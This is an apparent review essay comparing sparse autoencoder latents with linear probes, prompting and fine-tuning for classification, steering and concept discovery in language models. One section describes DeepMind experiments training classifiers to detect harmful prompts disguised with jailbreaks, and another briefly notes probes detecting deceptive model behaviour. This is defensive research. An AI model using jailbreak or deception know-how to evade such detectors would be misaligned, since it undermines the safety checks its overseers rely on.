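With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner would have picked a latent probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The difficult conditions were:

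- **Little data.** The number of training examples ranged from 2 to 1,024.
- **Class imbalance.** Positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- **Label noise.** The researchers reversed up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted test data.** In eight tasks, the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

With little data or imbalanced classes, adding latent probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The toolkit method does not work for noisy labels or shifted data, because the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression. The latent probe did no better on noisy labels and often did worse on shifted data. They repeated all the tests except those on shifted data with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a different type of autoencoder, and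 again found no average gain.

A sixth method has to be quite different from the other five to improve the toolkit, so a score of zero on this test could just mean that latent probes are redundant. But the researchers also compared latent probes with logistic regression alone, and the latent probes did worse on average in every condition. The researchers used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have favoured the baselines. They also picked the autoencoders and the values of *k* partly by their test scores, which may have favoured the latent probes.

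One of the failures on shifted data shows that a latent can be narrower than its label. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors" detected the phrase in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and the latent did not activate at all on the French phrase.

Newer autoencoder designs did not clearly help either. The researchers tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on a smaller Gemma model. Later designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

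### Finding faults in a dataset

Unlike linear probes, latents have labels, so they might be more useful for inspecting data than for classifying it. In a task to classify texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT, one latent reached an AUC of 0.82 but seemed to respond mainly to punctuation. The researchers looked at the texts and found that ChatGPT's more often ended in a full stop and people's in a space, so a classifier trained on this dataset might have learned only to detect full stops.

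They then tried to find the same fault without an autoencoder. They ran the linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and again found punctuation where the probe was most active.

Another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. It was often active on plainly ungrammatical sentences labelled as correct, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The votes of three language models on 1,000 sentences contradicted 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, but where the votes contradicted the labels, the single latent was right considerably more often.

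This is weak evidence of a remaining advantage for autoencoders. A classifier is right about a mislabelled sentence only when it disagrees with the label, and one that fits the labels poorly will disagree more often. Even random guessing would get half of these sentences right. All the classifiers had about the same accuracy over the whole set of corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences that had been labelled correctly.

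### A stronger baseline for pooled latents

In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that, on a dataset about biological weapons, probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents slightly outperformed probes trained on raw activations. They pooled the latents by taking each one's highest value over all the tokens in a text, so a latent for toxins would count even if toxins came up only in the first sentence. For the baseline, they did the same with each number in the raw activations.

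Taking the highest value across the text is a poor method for the baseline, although using it on both sides looks even-handed. A latent often has a meaning of its own, so its highest value shows whether something came up in the text. The highest value of a single number in a raw activation is usually less informative, because the number has no such meaning.

Kantamneni and colleagues designed a pooling method suited to raw activations. It learns two directions, *q* and *v*, and computes

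Σₜ *a*ₜ (*x*ₜ · *v*), with *a*ₜ = softmax(*x*ₜ · *q*)

where *x*ₜ is the activation at token *t*. The *a*ₜ are attention weights, which the softmax computes from the values *x*ₜ · *q*. Training therefore uses *q* to decide which tokens count and *v* to decide what to look for in them.

They counted the datasets on which a latent probe beat the baselines:

| Latent probe | Baselines | Wins for latents |
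|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

The text reports 60 datasets, but the full results list 46. The percentages fit 46 datasets, corresponding to one, nine and four wins.

Most of the pooled latents' apparent advantage came from using more of the text, which doesn't require an autoencoder. From the second row alone, the researchers could have reported that pooling makes latents competitive on a fifth of the datasets, but the pooled latents had access to the whole text and the baseline only to its last token. In a task on hate speech, the best latent probe scored 0.788, clearly above the last-token probe's 0.722 but below the attention-pooled probe's 0.812.

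The stronger baseline did not remove the whole gain, since four wins are still more than one, but with so few datasets a difference of three could easily be chance. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check Anthropic's result directly because they did not have its dataset.

### How the conclusion changed

Kantamneni and Engels had been more optimistic a few months earlier. After a two-week research sprint, they published a forum post. In its title they asked what autoencoder probing was good for and answered "Absolutely something!" They later changed the title and added a notice that their results were "now substantially more negative", with a link to the paper.

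In a second post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers reported that promising results for autoencoders disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. On some very noisy datasets, latent probes seemed to win when the researchers compared the best test scores, but when they chose the method on validation data, they could not reliably tell which would do better. They found this discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!"

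### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a post on a similar experiment. They wanted to detect prompts that ask for something harmful, including those with a jailbreak (extra text meant to get round a model's safety training). They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

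They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and validated them on 1,014. A further 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless disguises that the classifiers had not seen. The team expected latent probes to have an advantage on these examples, because a probe that uses a few well-chosen concepts should generalise better than one that may have learned quirks of the training set.

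The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar examples. They could use everything in the reconstructions, so the limit on the number of latents cannot explain the drop. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly when the prompts changed.

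Because the linear probe was almost perfect, the experiment could show that latents did worse but not that they did better. The team had said in advance that nearly matching the probe would be a good sign, so the latents' failure to do so is informative. Still, a harder task would have better tested whether latents can outperform a linear probe.

The sparse autoencoder also helped the team improve the linear probe used as a baseline. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts was a latent for question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. The team removed this and other differences in format before training the final probes. Without the autoencoder, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team thought it could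 plausibly have found the problem by other means, given more time, and cited the punctuation result from Kantamneni and colleagues.

### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, at least for now. They thought autoencoders were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also based the decision on negative results from other researchers, including work on unlearning (making a model lose specific knowledge) and steering.

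They expected to keep using autoencoders, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour, and did not conclude that autoencoders are useless or that others should stop working on them. The same post describes a new training penalty that removes latents active on too many tokens.

They also left open why the latents had failed. The autoencoder may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which the team thought better training might fix. Or harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to express it. The problem may then lie in the method itself, because researchers want autoencoders to isolate this kind of concept. The team said they were less sure than before that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

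The critics in this dispute had largely built the method themselves, whereas in the dispute over subspace patching the inventors of DAS had defended their method against outsiders. Seven of the eight people who signed the post had helped make Gemma Scope. The Google DeepMind team had said in an earlier progress update that its two main goals were to scale autoencoders to larger models and study their basic science. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues.

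This makes it unlikely that the autoencoders failed because the testers were hostile or did not know how to use them. But the two results are not fully independent, since they share two researchers, a family of models and a collection of autoencoders. More independent evidence came from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and, according to Smith and colleagues, also found that linear probes outperformed latents at detecting deceptive behaviour.

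The team later applied the same thinking to its other work. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for judging interpretability research by measurable tasks connected to safety goals, and no longer by progress towards a complete understanding of a model.

### Classifiers that did better with latents

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion with the same Gemma Scope autoencoders. Their tasks were detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic comments in several languages. They summed each latent's values over all the tokens, set the total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained logistic regression on the results for all the latents rather than a selected few. For example, a latent for insults with the values 0, 0.4,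 3.1 and 0 on four tokens has a total of 3.5, which becomes 1.

In an experiment with varying amounts of training data, these classifiers had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for probes on the raw activations. They also usually beat a classifier based on word counts. In another experiment, latents from a 2-billion-parameter model were nearly as good as a 9-billion-parameter model's own latents at predicting whether the larger model would answer a question correctly.

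The main comparison is not fair by the standard of equal access, because the latent classifiers used every token and the raw-activation probes used only the last one. The same mismatch had produced most of the apparent advantage in the pooling experiment. Gallifant and colleagues did not test an attention-pooled probe. Their results are also less one-sided than their abstract suggests. When they tested toxicity classifiers across languages, using all the latents gave the best individual scores, but a small selection of latents did better on average and varied less.

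Kantamneni and colleagues tried to check part of this result by using the same threshold to turn pooled latents into zeros and ones, which made their probes worse. But they pooled each latent by taking its highest value instead of its total, and they used 128 latents instead of all of them. Their check is therefore evidence against the threshold as a general improvement, but it did not test the complete recipe that Gallifant and colleagues used.

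Both papers appeared in February 2025, and each discusses the other, so readers of either can find the opposing result. Kantamneni and colleagues later published theirs at ICML, and Gallifant and colleagues published theirs at EMNLP. The EMNLP paper still cites the early "Absolutely something!" post among reports that latents can outperform ordinary probes. The correction notice on the post reaches people who visit the page, but not those who only read papers citing its old conclusion.

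### Why the findings need not conflict

Lamsiyah and colleagues argue in their October 2026 survey that the positive and negative results are compatible because the studies address different questions. Gallifant and colleagues showed that one way of using latents beats a last-token probe on certain safety tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that latents seldom add anything when practitioners already have strong alternatives. Bail and colleagues used a different method from either, training the dictionary for the classification task itself.

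According to the survey, pooling should not be treated as the whole explanation for the disagreement, because studies on both sides used it. The studies differed in their tasks, how they selected latents and the classifiers they trained. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to keep the model, layer, data, labels and tuning budget the same and vary the other choices one at a time.

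This account correctly explains why neither paper refutes the other, but it does not make their claims equally well supported. Gallifant and colleagues' claim that latents outperform raw activations depends on a baseline known to be weak. The attention-pooled probe would be easy to run on their tasks. Until someone does, their result is stronger evidence that latents can make good classifiers than that they outperform raw activations.

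### Replies from people who still use autoencoders

A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that even an ideal autoencoder, with one latent for each of the model's concepts and no reconstruction error, might do worse than a linear probe in this comparison. The model may not represent the relevant concept at layer 20, or may represent it as a combination of many simpler ones. A linear probe can still work by combining hundreds of weak signals, but a probe limited to a few latents cannot. The commenter thought a fair test would try every method at several layers.

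One reply accepted that using a single layer somewhat favoured the linear probes, but doubted that it made a big difference. The choice of layer cannot explain the DeepMind result, because the linear probe's near-perfect score shows that the information was present and easy to read. The point about combinations could explain it, as Smith and colleagues had themselves suggested.

The commenter argued more broadly that probing is the wrong test because people mainly want autoencoders for finding concepts they did not already know to look for. Another participant in the thread agreed that the results matter little to someone who wants only that. Peng and colleagues also recommend autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly advise researchers to start with a well-tuned probe for a property they can name in advance, and consider an autoencoder more attractive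 when researchers want a vocabulary of concepts to reuse across many questions.

The experiments on faulty datasets support this position only in part. Kantamneni and Engels conceded that latents made the faults much easier to find, largely because a public website already lists the Gemma Scope autoencoders' latents with their labels. They also suspected that their alternative, a linear probe, would miss a fault that was only the second or third strongest clue in the data. But the probe found the same faults in the cases they tested, so the advantage they demonstrated for autoencoders was mostly convenience. They suggested a contest in which researchers do a large amount of such work in a short time, and thought autoencoders might win it.

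People who build autoencoders have also adopted the critics' test. The sae-probes measure in SAEBench is based on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. Chanin found it to be the most reliable of the measures he audited.

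## Sparse autoencoders against prompting and simple steering

Sparse autoencoders had also seemed promising for steering, as with Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge chatbot, but prompting can also make a model talk about the bridge.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on hundreds of concepts, and latents performed far worse than prompting. Five of the eight researchers behind this criticism had earlier signed the reply that defended DAS against the charge of illusion.

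### Steering with and without an autoencoder

To steer with a latent, AxBench adds a multiple of the latent's direction *d* to the activation *x* at each token in one layer:

*x* + *αd*

The strength *α* is a steering factor multiplied by the latent's highest recorded activation on Neuronpedia, a public website that lists latents and their labels. The choice of strength greatly affects the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a latent for hair and a text that begins "She saw a". At a low strength, the model continues the text by describing a woman in black clothes. At the best strength, it describes a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a high strength it only repeats the word "hair".

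Difference in means requires only texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, with no autoencoder. The researcher averages the activations for each set, subtracts the average for the texts without the concept from the average for those with it, and adds a multiple of the result to *x*. Fine-tuning trains the model on texts that contain the concept. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. For prompting, a second language model writes an instruction, such as to mention baseball in every reply, and the researcher puts it before the user's request.

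### How AxBench scored the methods

The benchmark uses the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 latents from the Gemma Scope autoencoders and used their Neuronpedia labels as the concepts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote answers that contained each concept. These answers and ordinary ones from Gemma made up the 144 training examples per concept.

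The task in the detection test is to decide whether a text contains the concept. The test includes hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in another sense, such as a text about bank loans when the concept is river banks.

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A language model, again GPT-4o-mini, rates each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it contains the concept (*c*), relates to the instruction (*i*) and is fluent (*f*). The score is the harmonic mean

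3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show what this rewards. A model steered towards alcohol correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then warned against excessive drinking. It got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so 1.5 overall. Steered towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing and scored 0.

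For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors, chose the best one on five instructions and reported its score on another five. The table gives averages over the four layers. ReFT-r1, their own method, learns a single direction from the labelled examples for both detection and steering. LoReFT trains small edits to the activations and counts here as fine-tuning.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
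|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model, level with LoReFT, and 1.07 on the larger one, far above every other method. Difference in means beat the latents by a much smaller margin. At layer 31 of the larger model it scored 0.158 and the latents 0.140, and over all four layers it won 58.7% of the concept-by-concept comparisons, with ties counted as half. Several other simple steering directions, including the linear probe's, did worse than the latents. The evidence against using latents for steering therefore comes mainly from the results for prompting, fine-tuning and ReFT-r1.

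The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept evidently does not always work for producing it.

### Labels, selection and the judge

AxBench tests a latent against its label, so a wrong label counts as a failure to steer. The detection results suggest that many labels were poor. The latent labelled with a concept detected it with an AUC of only 0.695, while the best latent in the same dictionary, chosen with the training examples, reached 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels lean towards single words and miss more abstract ideas, and that the low scores are "at least partially" due to this. Still, people who steer with latents usually find them by these labels, so the benchmark fairly tests the tool as they use it.

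Even a correct label describes the texts that activate a latent, and these may differ from what the latent adds to the output. Choosing latents with labelled examples has the same limitation, because it favours latents that detect a concept well. This would explain why latents that were better at detecting concepts were no better at steering.

A defender can also object to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, because it wrote the steering prompts as well as rating the results. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that it seemed to rate wrongly. For example, a model steered towards Spain wrote a code comment in Spanish and got 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers higher than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

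Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because the models were trained to follow instructions. That training explains why prompting works so well, but it doesn't justify leaving prompting out of a comparison of ways to control a model.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argue that latents steer well if researchers select them by what they do to the output. They first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most directly promotes, which they get by multiplying the direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into token scores. Then they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," while strongly amplifying the latent. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest and compute

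*P* = (1 − *r*/|*V*|) · *p*

where *r* is its rank, *p* its probability and |*V*| the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is *P* with the latent amplified minus *P* without it. A latent that raises one of its tokens from almost nothing to the top of the ranking, with a probability of 0.8, scores about 0.8.

They also define a latent's input score as the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in its list of 20. Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. One in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The hair latent, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Latents with high output scores are mostly in the last third of the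 layers, so layer 20 of the 42 in Gemma-2-9B was an unfavourable place to test latents.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B and dropped latents with low output scores:

| Latents | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
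| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement from the first row to the last, but part of that gain appeared before they filtered anything. At layer 31, about three quarters of it came from repeating the experiment and the rest from filtering by output score. Compared with their own unfiltered result, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

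Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores were higher because they had sampled different instructions or because language-model judges are unstable. Their judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not GPT-4o-mini. The order of the arithmetic is another likely cause. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the five test instructions and then take the harmonic mean, which never lowers the score and often raises it. Suppose two answers are rated for concept, instruction and fluency, and one gets 2, 0 and 2 while the other gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both answers 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

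This undermines the comparison with LoRA and ReFT-r1, whose scores Arad and colleagues copied from AxBench, but not the comparison between filtered and unfiltered latents, which used the same arithmetic. At layer 20, the best comparable method was ReFT-r1, with 0.630, and latents reach 86.7% of that score. Arad and colleagues mistakenly give 90.7%, which is the ratio to LoRA's 0.602.

The filter also leaves some concepts without a latent. In a separate experiment across all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. The filtered scores are averaged over only the remaining concepts, while LoRA's is averaged over all 500. The results are good evidence that some latents steer well and that a quick test can find them, but a user whose concept has no such latent still needs another method.

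### Retests and new labels

Other researchers have confirmed the diagnosis more clearly than the remedy. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 215 latents with reliable descriptions of both input and output, and found that the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of them. For example, one latent responds to tourism but promotes place names such as Malibu and Kauai. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best for steering towards it.

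But when Liu and colleagues applied the output score to Gemma-2-2B with AxBench's own code, it brought no gain. They measured the average score while varying how many concepts each filter kept. Their own filter, in which a language model judges each latent from its two descriptions, did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. They say this does not refute Arad and colleagues, because the model, the judge, the instructions and the rule for choosing the steering factor all differed. Selection by output can also work on Gemma-2-2B. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected latents by a different measure of their effect on the model's predictions. This raised the score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.142 to 0.289, and the relative gain on Gemma-2-2B was larger.

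Jørgensen and Hansen, who call their paper a "partial rebuttal" of AxBench, replaced the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others. They required a minimum output score and kept at most the 50 best pairs of latent and tag for each forum. On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as AxBench reported for LoRA. Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference.

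One control supports Jørgensen and Hansen's explanation. With 100 random latents and the original Neuronpedia labels, their set-up gave results close to AxBench's, so the improvement came from the new pairs of latents and tags rather than the rest of the method. But the procedure picks the tags that latents match best, while LoRA's score comes from AxBench's concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the old labels, which suggests that the tags are easier concepts. A fair comparison would train LoRA on the same tags. The procedure also failed on Llama-3.1-8B, where they could not get latents to steer well.

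Both replies dispute AxBench's measurement with some success, since its scores for latents underestimate what well-chosen latents can do. They don't dispute that prompting ranks first, and Jørgensen and Hansen even describe steering with latents as "*controlled* damage" to the model, more useful in research than in products.

### The ranking in 2026

Prompting has kept its lead. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting baseline on Gemma-2-9B and got a score of 1.079, almost exactly the original figure. Methods that learn a steering direction from examples have improved, though this is not progress for autoencoders. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with AxBench, used a better training objective and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters.

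Other recent scores are hard to place in the ranking. LoRA scores 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) but about 0.64 in AxBench, because the 2026 test used different instructions and shorter answers. Such a large difference for the same method is a good reason not to compare a latent's score from one paper with a baseline's score from another.

Studies that test steering on both sparse autoencoder features and ordinary activations disagree about which works better. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered answers towards six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating, by optimising sparse features for each level. This beat similar methods on ordinary activations at five levels, though at one of the five only by 1.399 to 1.389. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark on making Llama-3.1-8B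 answer in a chosen language, where difference in means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on autoencoder latents. The two versions used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

### Discovering concepts instead of acting on them

Peng and colleagues largely accept the negative results, including the probing results and Google DeepMind's decision to give autoencoders a lower priority, but argue that they concern the wrong task. Their argument has four premises:

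- In the tasks where autoencoders lost, such as probing and steering, the researcher names a concept at the start.
- In the tasks where they did well, the concept is the result. One such task is to find out what makes people click on a headline. Another is to find out what a model represents while it writes a rhyme.
- There are many good ways to act on a concept one can name, but few ways to list candidates nobody has thought of.
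- Mistakes cost less in discovery. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can label the headlines directly and check. An unreliable latent in a detector or a steering method damages the result itself.

The first two premises describe only a few studies, and Movva, a joint first author of the paper, also led the work on headlines. But that work did include baselines, and hypotheses from an autoencoder were statistically significant more often than those from a prompted language model or from topic models. Human raters also found the autoencoder's hypotheses more helpful.

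The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which can be tested. Researchers would give an autoencoder and a simpler method the same texts, preferably with a known difference hidden in them, and compare how many real differences each finds and how many of its suggestions fail on new data. If the simpler method did as well, autoencoders would have no advantage in discovery either.

Peng and colleagues changed their paper's title and softened its claims before it appeared at ICML in 2026. They now say that autoencoders may also be useful for known concepts, and cite Arad and colleagues as evidence. In their reply, they accept the measured results and make a narrower claim for autoencoders. Others have adopted the distinction between known and unknown concepts, including *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses autoencoders to generate hypotheses in social science.

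### Discovery against a stronger baseline

One discovery task is to find how two language models differ by comparing their answers to the same prompts. The researcher runs both sets of answers through a third model with an autoencoder attached, then looks for latents that are active more often in one set. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported that this method found bigger differences, at lower cost, than two baselines in which a language model compared the answers.

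Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, retested the claim with an improved baseline. A language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and the method then groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. They also objected to the earlier measure, the difference in how often a behaviour occurs in the two models. Suppose one suggested difference applies to 10% of answer pairs and always identifies the right model, while another applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. Both score 10 percentage points on that measure, though the second is barely better than guessing. Kempf and colleagues therefore reported frequency and accuracy separately, on 500 new prompts.

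On these measures the two methods did about equally well in three tests. In the first, both detected that a model had been trained to give risky financial advice, but only the language-model baseline detected that its answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. The second test compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The baseline reported that the newer version used more tables, and the autoencoder method reported the same change as more pipe and hyphen characters. In the third, neither method detected that a model had been trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never showed in its answers to these prompts.

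This result would count against the third premise, at least for comparing texts. It does not bear on the other kind of discovery, finding a concept that a model represents but does not express, such as the user's assumed gender. That requires access to the model's activations, and both methods here analyse only what the models wrote. A separate comparison is needed to tell whether autoencoders do it better than simpler methods.

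### Separate papers

AxBench appeared at ICML in 2025. Arad and colleagues replied at EMNLP later that year, and Peng and colleagues replied at ICML in 2026. The papers are not formally linked, so a reader who starts from AxBench has to find the replies by searching for later papers that cite it. Wu and colleagues do not seem to have answered any of the replies in print.

The critics' mistakes also go unanswered, even when a one-sentence reply would correct them. AxBench chose a steering strength separately for each concept, but Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all latents, and they present their own choice of a strength for each latent as an improvement.

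## Comments attached to papers

A comment could correct a mistake like Jørgensen and Hansen's, which is too small to justify a paper. Researchers have published comments on interpretability and closely related work in five main places: the review pages on OpenReview, the online journal Distill, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits articles, ICLR's blog post track, and internet forums. The table shows how each does on the six tests.

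| Test | OpenReview (ICLR) | Distill | Transformer Circuits | ICLR blog posts | Forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can use it | For two weeks | By invitation | By invitation | Once a year | Any time |
| Experts check the criticism | Not necessarily | Editors and authors | The article's authors | Reviewers | Only if they join in |
| Readers of the paper see it | On the review page, not in the PDF | On a separate site | In the article | On a separate site | On a separate site |
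| Authors can answer | Yes | Yes, beside the comment | Yes, beside the comment | Not in the post itself | Yes |
| It earns credit | Little | A citable article | A signed note | A reviewed publication | Little |
| It can change the claim's status | Before the decision | If the authors revise | If the authors revise | If the authors revise | If the authors revise |

### Public comments on OpenReview

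Anyone with an OpenReview account can comment on an ICLR submission, but only during the public discussion period. For the 2027 conference, this ran from 29 October to 11 November 2026. The period planned for the 2026 conference was longer, at about three weeks. Outsiders must give their names, although reviewers stay anonymous. Authors can upload revised versions until the last day of the discussion, so a commenter who finds an error in time may get it fixed before the decision, which for the 2027 conference was on 9 December. The comments stay online afterwards.

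Other venues mostly let outsiders read the discussion rather than join it. ICML began publishing the reviews and author responses of accepted papers in 2025. For 2026, it also publishes the originally submitted version, so readers can see how a claim changed during review. NeurIPS gives authors whose papers are rejected two weeks to opt in to having their papers and reviews published too. At both conferences, authors, reviewers and area chairs (the organisers who handle individual papers) hold the discussion, and the public reads it afterwards. TMLR also reviews openly on OpenReview, with separate discussion dates for each paper.

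Even a timely comment may change little. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a comment that Schaeffer posted in December 2024 on *Strong Model Collapse*, an ICLR 2025 submission about training models on generated data. He alleged that the paper deliberately left out contradictory evidence. The area chair rejected the paper, but the conference overruled the rejection and selected the paper for a highlighted "spotlight" presentation. This is Schaeffer's own account, and he had co-written research on the other side of the dispute. It does not show whether the organisers ignored his comment or considered it and disagreed.

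Their other example is a comment Andreas Kirsch posted the same month on a runner-up for the NeurIPS 2024 best paper award, asking for credit for earlier work. NeurIPS papers sometimes receive public comments after acceptance, but Schaeffer and colleagues think such comments are too hard to find and carry too little weight to amend the scientific record.

Neither example is about interpretability. In the disputes described so far, critics published papers, preprints and forum posts instead of attaching comments to the papers, and some had little choice because of the timing. Wu and colleagues released their reply to the illusion paper in late January 2024, after ICLR's discussion of that paper had ended, so their objections could not appear on its review page while they might still have influenced the final text.

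Open commenting also has risks. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of anonymous authors, reviewers and area chairs. Details of more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the total, soon circulated online. The next morning, the organisers found that someone had named the reviewers of 600 papers in public comments. They deleted the comments and froze public commenting five days before the discussion was due to end.

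The organisers also restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion, because people had been harassing reviewers and offering them bribes. This also undid any score reductions that reviewers had made because a public comment exposed a real flaw. ICLR still kept its rule on public comments for 2027.

### An invited discussion in Distill

Distill was an online journal known for interactive articles about machine learning. In 2019 it organised a discussion of the preprint *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). An adversarial example is an input, here an image, with a change that people barely notice but that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues attributed such errors to "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but are easily disturbed and mean nothing to people. Like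 interpretability claims, this explanation concerns what a network uses to reach its answers.

The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used images altered to fool a classifier, each labelled with the classifier's wrong answer. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these images did much better than guessing on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must therefore have contained information useful for recognising real cats.

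*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) appeared in Distill three months after the preprint it discusses. Distill invited some commenters because they were already working on the results and others for their expertise, according to the discussion. Chris Olah, a Distill editor, ran the exchange and edited the comments. All parties could respond before the final version, and Distill printed the original authors' answer beneath each of the six comments. Each comment can be cited separately, and the discussion lists all 12 participants as authors.

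Some commenters spent weeks on new experiments. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each independently replicated the main experiment. Goh also tested a less interesting explanation for the result, that the alterations had added faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He found that this contributed a little when the wrong labels were random, but found no evidence of it when they followed a fixed rule. The authors replied that they had designed the fixed-rule version partly to exclude this explanation.

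### A critique with the authors' answer beneath it

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. To construct them, he altered an image *x* with the correct label *y* so as to minimise

L(*f*, *x*, *t*) + average of L(*f*ᵢ, *x*, *y*)

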